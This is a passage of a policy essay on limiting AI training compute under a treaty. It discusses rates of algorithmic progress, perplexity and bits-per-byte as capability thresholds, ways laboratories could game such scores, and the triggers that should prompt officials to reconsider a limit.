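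The true rate still matters for whatever the perplexity limit leaves out. If post-training supplies half of algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude, models at the limit would keep improving by about 1.2x a year when the overall rate is 1.5x, by 1.7x when it is 3x and by 3.2x when it is 10x. A separate cap on post-training compute would help, and the MIRI draft sets one of 10^23 FLOP for models that developers trained before the treaty. But better post-training methods would weaken this compute cap too, at a rate nobody has measured.

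Scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that he can reduce perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size. If two models predict a file equally well but one splits it into 8% fewer tokens, its average error per token is about 9% higher, which is about the gap between GPT-4's 0.91 and GPT-3.5's 0.99. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the flat stretch may hide some real improvement in pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, which thezvi considers possible but doubtful.

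With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that laboratories using different tokens could report bits per byte, which is the total error divided by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens.

That solves the token problem, but the score still depends on the choice of test data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well. Laboratories now benefit from low scores, but a laboratory close to an agreed limit would benefit from a high one. It could raise its score on code by leaving code out of pretraining and adding it afterwards. Inspectors could make this harder by testing on several kinds of text and choosing them late, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

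Someone also has to choose the limit, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. He writes that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. Perplexity also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and he expects each small improvement near the floor to bring a larger gain in ability. A limit a few hundredths too low could be a serious mistake. Using perplexity removes much of the uncertainty about how fast pretraining algorithms improve, but it doesn't show which models are dangerous.

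### What a cap proposal should state

A proposal that limits compute should state:

- whether its rate describes frontier or catch-up progress, and which years and models the rate comes from;
- whether the rate covers post-training, and how much of it came from larger training runs that the cap would prevent;
- how far the cap itself should slow progress, and which laboratories outside it will go on finding new methods;
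- how long the margin lasts at 1.5x, 3x and 10x a year, and at 20x if somebody has already reached the capability;
- who can change the limit, how quickly, and whether it stays, falls or lapses if they disagree.

Officials should reconsider the limit when they see any of the following. The numbers are judgements based on a planned rate of 3x a year, and negotiators could adjust them.

- A model within the cap matches one that took ten times more compute, and does so within a year. At 3x this should take about two years.
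- A new method's advantage grows each time researchers test it at a larger size, as the transformer's did.
- A major laboratory's models improve at 1.5 times their earlier pace for six months without faster growth in compute.
- Models of the permitted size get much better at difficult tasks while their perplexity stays the same.
- Two years of tests at permitted sizes show progress below 1.5x a year, in which case the limit may be tighter than it needs to be.
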